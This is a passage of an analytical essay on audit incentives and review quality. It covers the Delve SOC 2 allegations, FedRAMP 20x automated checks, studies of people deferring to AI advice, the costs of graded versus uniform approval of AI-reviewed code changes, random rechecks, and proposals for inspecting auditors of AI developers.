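Even by Delve's own account, the incentives are weak. Delve sells speed and can also introduce the auditor, who then has a reason to keep Delve happy. Delve also says customers can edit a draft report before the auditors independently test the controls. Some drafting in advance is normal, because a SOC 2 report includes the company's own description of its system. But a reader who sees the same wording in hundreds of reports can't tell whether the auditors tested hundreds of similar companies or didn't test any.

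The best part of Delve's response is its offer to arrange free repeat audits by other accredited firms and free attempts by outside specialists to break into customers' systems, which could produce new evidence. Delve also moved its exchanges with auditors into channels that customers can see. Repeat audits with a published failure rate would be more persuasive than any denial, though an auditor whom Delve introduces and presumably pays still has some of the old incentives.

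Customers also have reason to ask how thorough a review was. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be legally liable if certifications they relied on turn out to be flawed.

### Continuous checks under FedRAMP 20x

The US government's FedRAMP programme approves cloud services for federal agencies. Providers traditionally wrote hundreds of pages describing their security, and assessors reviewed them. In 2025 the government began testing FedRAMP 20x, in which providers instead show that they meet a set of "key security indicators", using automated checks as far as possible. These checks keep running after approval. An independent assessor examines how the provider produces the results.

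Checking settings directly makes one kind of faking harder. A company can copy an encryption policy from a template, but a daily check of every database's settings tests that company's own databases. It also catches a setting that someone switches off in March, which an annual audit might not find until December.

The provider still pays the assessor and usually writes the checks. A check that covers only the main database will pass every day even if a forgotten copy is unprotected. The assessor should therefore test the checks, for example by switching off encryption on a harmless test database and seeing whether the alarm goes off. Automated checks also provide little evidence of judgement, such as whether the person who approved a code change understood it. Gomez and colleagues point out that more frequent auditing keeps the results current but places a greater burden on development and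 safety teams.

### Whether people use the grade

Grading achieves nothing if people treat every approval as final. Experiments suggest that people respond to information about an AI's reliability, but not enough for us to rely on that response.

In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. People switched to the model's answer more often when its stated accuracy was higher. Their trust also depended on how often they saw the model get things right, which could change the effect of the stated accuracy.

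That is a problem for grades on code, because most missed flaws stay hidden at first. If 6.6% of lightly reviewed changes are flawed and one in ten of those causes visible trouble in the first month, the light reviewer will appear to an engineer to be right more than 99% of the time, and the low grade will soon seem needlessly cautious.

Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) showed people a model's confidence in each of its predictions about strangers' incomes. People relied on the model more when it was confident, as they should, but their final answers were no more accurate. They may have known too little to correct the model when it was unsure. An engineer who sees a low grade needs the time and knowledge to act on it.

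Experts can also defer too much. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

Schwartz and Seaman's mock jurors seemed to respond to a plain statement of what the patent office had not seen, so a note such as "nobody tested refunds in yen", which also shows the engineer where to look, may work better than "Tier 2". The company could test this by giving its engineers approved changes with planted flaws, showing half the engineers the note and the other half the tier, and counting how many flaws each group finds. For code that moves money, the company shouldn't rely on engineers to heed a note or a tier. The release system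 can hold a lightly reviewed payment change until a person has looked at it.

### The case for one rule

A company could avoid much of this by giving every approval the same weight. Authors would know in advance what an approval allows, and nobody would argue about grades or try to get a better one.

Disputes over grades can cost more than grading saves. Suppose the payment company approves 10,000 changes a year and treats them all as lightly reviewed. For 250 of them, the review was in fact deep and a flaw would cost about $5,000. The uniform rule sends these to a person at $100 each, for a total of $25,000. At the earlier rates, human review of a deeply reviewed change prevents only about $40 of expected harm, so the 250 reviews prevent about $10,000. Skipping them, as grading would allow, would save a net $15,000. But if authors disputed the grade on 2% of all changes, and each dispute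 took $100 of someone's time, the disputes would cost $20,000 and the uniform rule would be cheaper. If they disputed 0.5%, the disputes would cost $5,000 and grading would be cheaper.

The case for one rule depends heavily on how often people argue. It is strong in court, where each side has lawyers and a lot to gain, and weaker inside a company that can calculate grades from logs and refuse appeals.

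A uniform rule can be gamed too. If every review earns the same approval, authors and suppliers have no reason to pay for more than the cheapest one that qualifies. Buyers who ask only whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report are in effect using a uniform rule, and accountants now worry about SOC 2 work done quickly and in high volume. A uniform rule therefore needs someone to enforce a minimum standard for reviews.

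The payment company could keep one rule for ordinary changes and grade only those where a flaw would be expensive. It should still record review depth for every change. Authors would have much less reason to pad the record for ordinary changes, since they would gain nothing by it.

### What the remedies cost

The most useful remedy is to repeat a random sample of reviews in more depth. If the company rechecks 5% of its light approvals, a team that pads the record on 40 changes has an 87% chance that at least one will be rechecked. Random sampling also avoids the selection effects that distort other measures of flaws.

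For 10,000 light approvals, that means 500 deep reviews. At $20 each, they would cost $10,000. At the earlier rates, they would find about 30 flawed changes and wrongly flag 23 sound ones. If a person spends $100 of time on each report, the total is about $15,300, or a little over $500 per flaw found. The deep reviewer should be a different model or use different methods.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat combined random checks on auditors with a change in who paid them. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some plants instead. These auditors earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. In the second year, their pay also depended on their accuracy. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that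 a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the payment alone mattered.

Inside a company, this could mean that a central team chooses and pays for the AI reviewer, and authors can't switch models. That team might buy reviews that are too shallow, because it pays for them but doesn't bear the consequences of the flaws they miss. It should therefore also be accountable for the results of the random rechecks.

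For patents, Wasserman proposes raising examination fees to cover the full cost of examination and abolishing the issue fee. Renewal fees would go into a separate fund that subsidises small applicants. Applicants would pay more before knowing whether they will get a patent. She expects that even doubling the examination fee would deter few of them, because lawyers' bills make up most of the cost of a patent. That seems more plausible for a large company than for an inventor working alone, who would depend on the subsidy.

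Audits of AI developers are harder to fund this way, because no central payer exists yet. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer. In the meantime, they want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Waiting periods could do harm in a field with few experts, since they keep some of the best-informed people out of work where they are needed.

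They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. SOC 2 work has a milder version, in which accounting firms review each other and an expert sometimes then checks the reviewing firm's conclusion on a particular job. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says these extra checks have improved the work of both the firms and their reviewers, but the AICPA publishes that journal and helps run the peer review programme.

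An inspecting body costs money, and it can end up checking whether the paperwork is complete instead of whether the audit would have caught anything. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports that in July the PCAOB appointed a 12-member council to advise on making inspection reports more useful and using more AI. An inspecting body can also lose political support. The Journal of Accountancy reported that in 2025 some members of Congress tried to fold the PCAOB into the Securities and Exchange Commission through a budget bill, until a Senate official ruled that the provision didn't qualify. An inspector of AI auditors would be more useful if it planted faults in systems due for audit and published how many each auditor found. Many developers would resist letting it tamper with their systems, so it would probably have to start with test copies.
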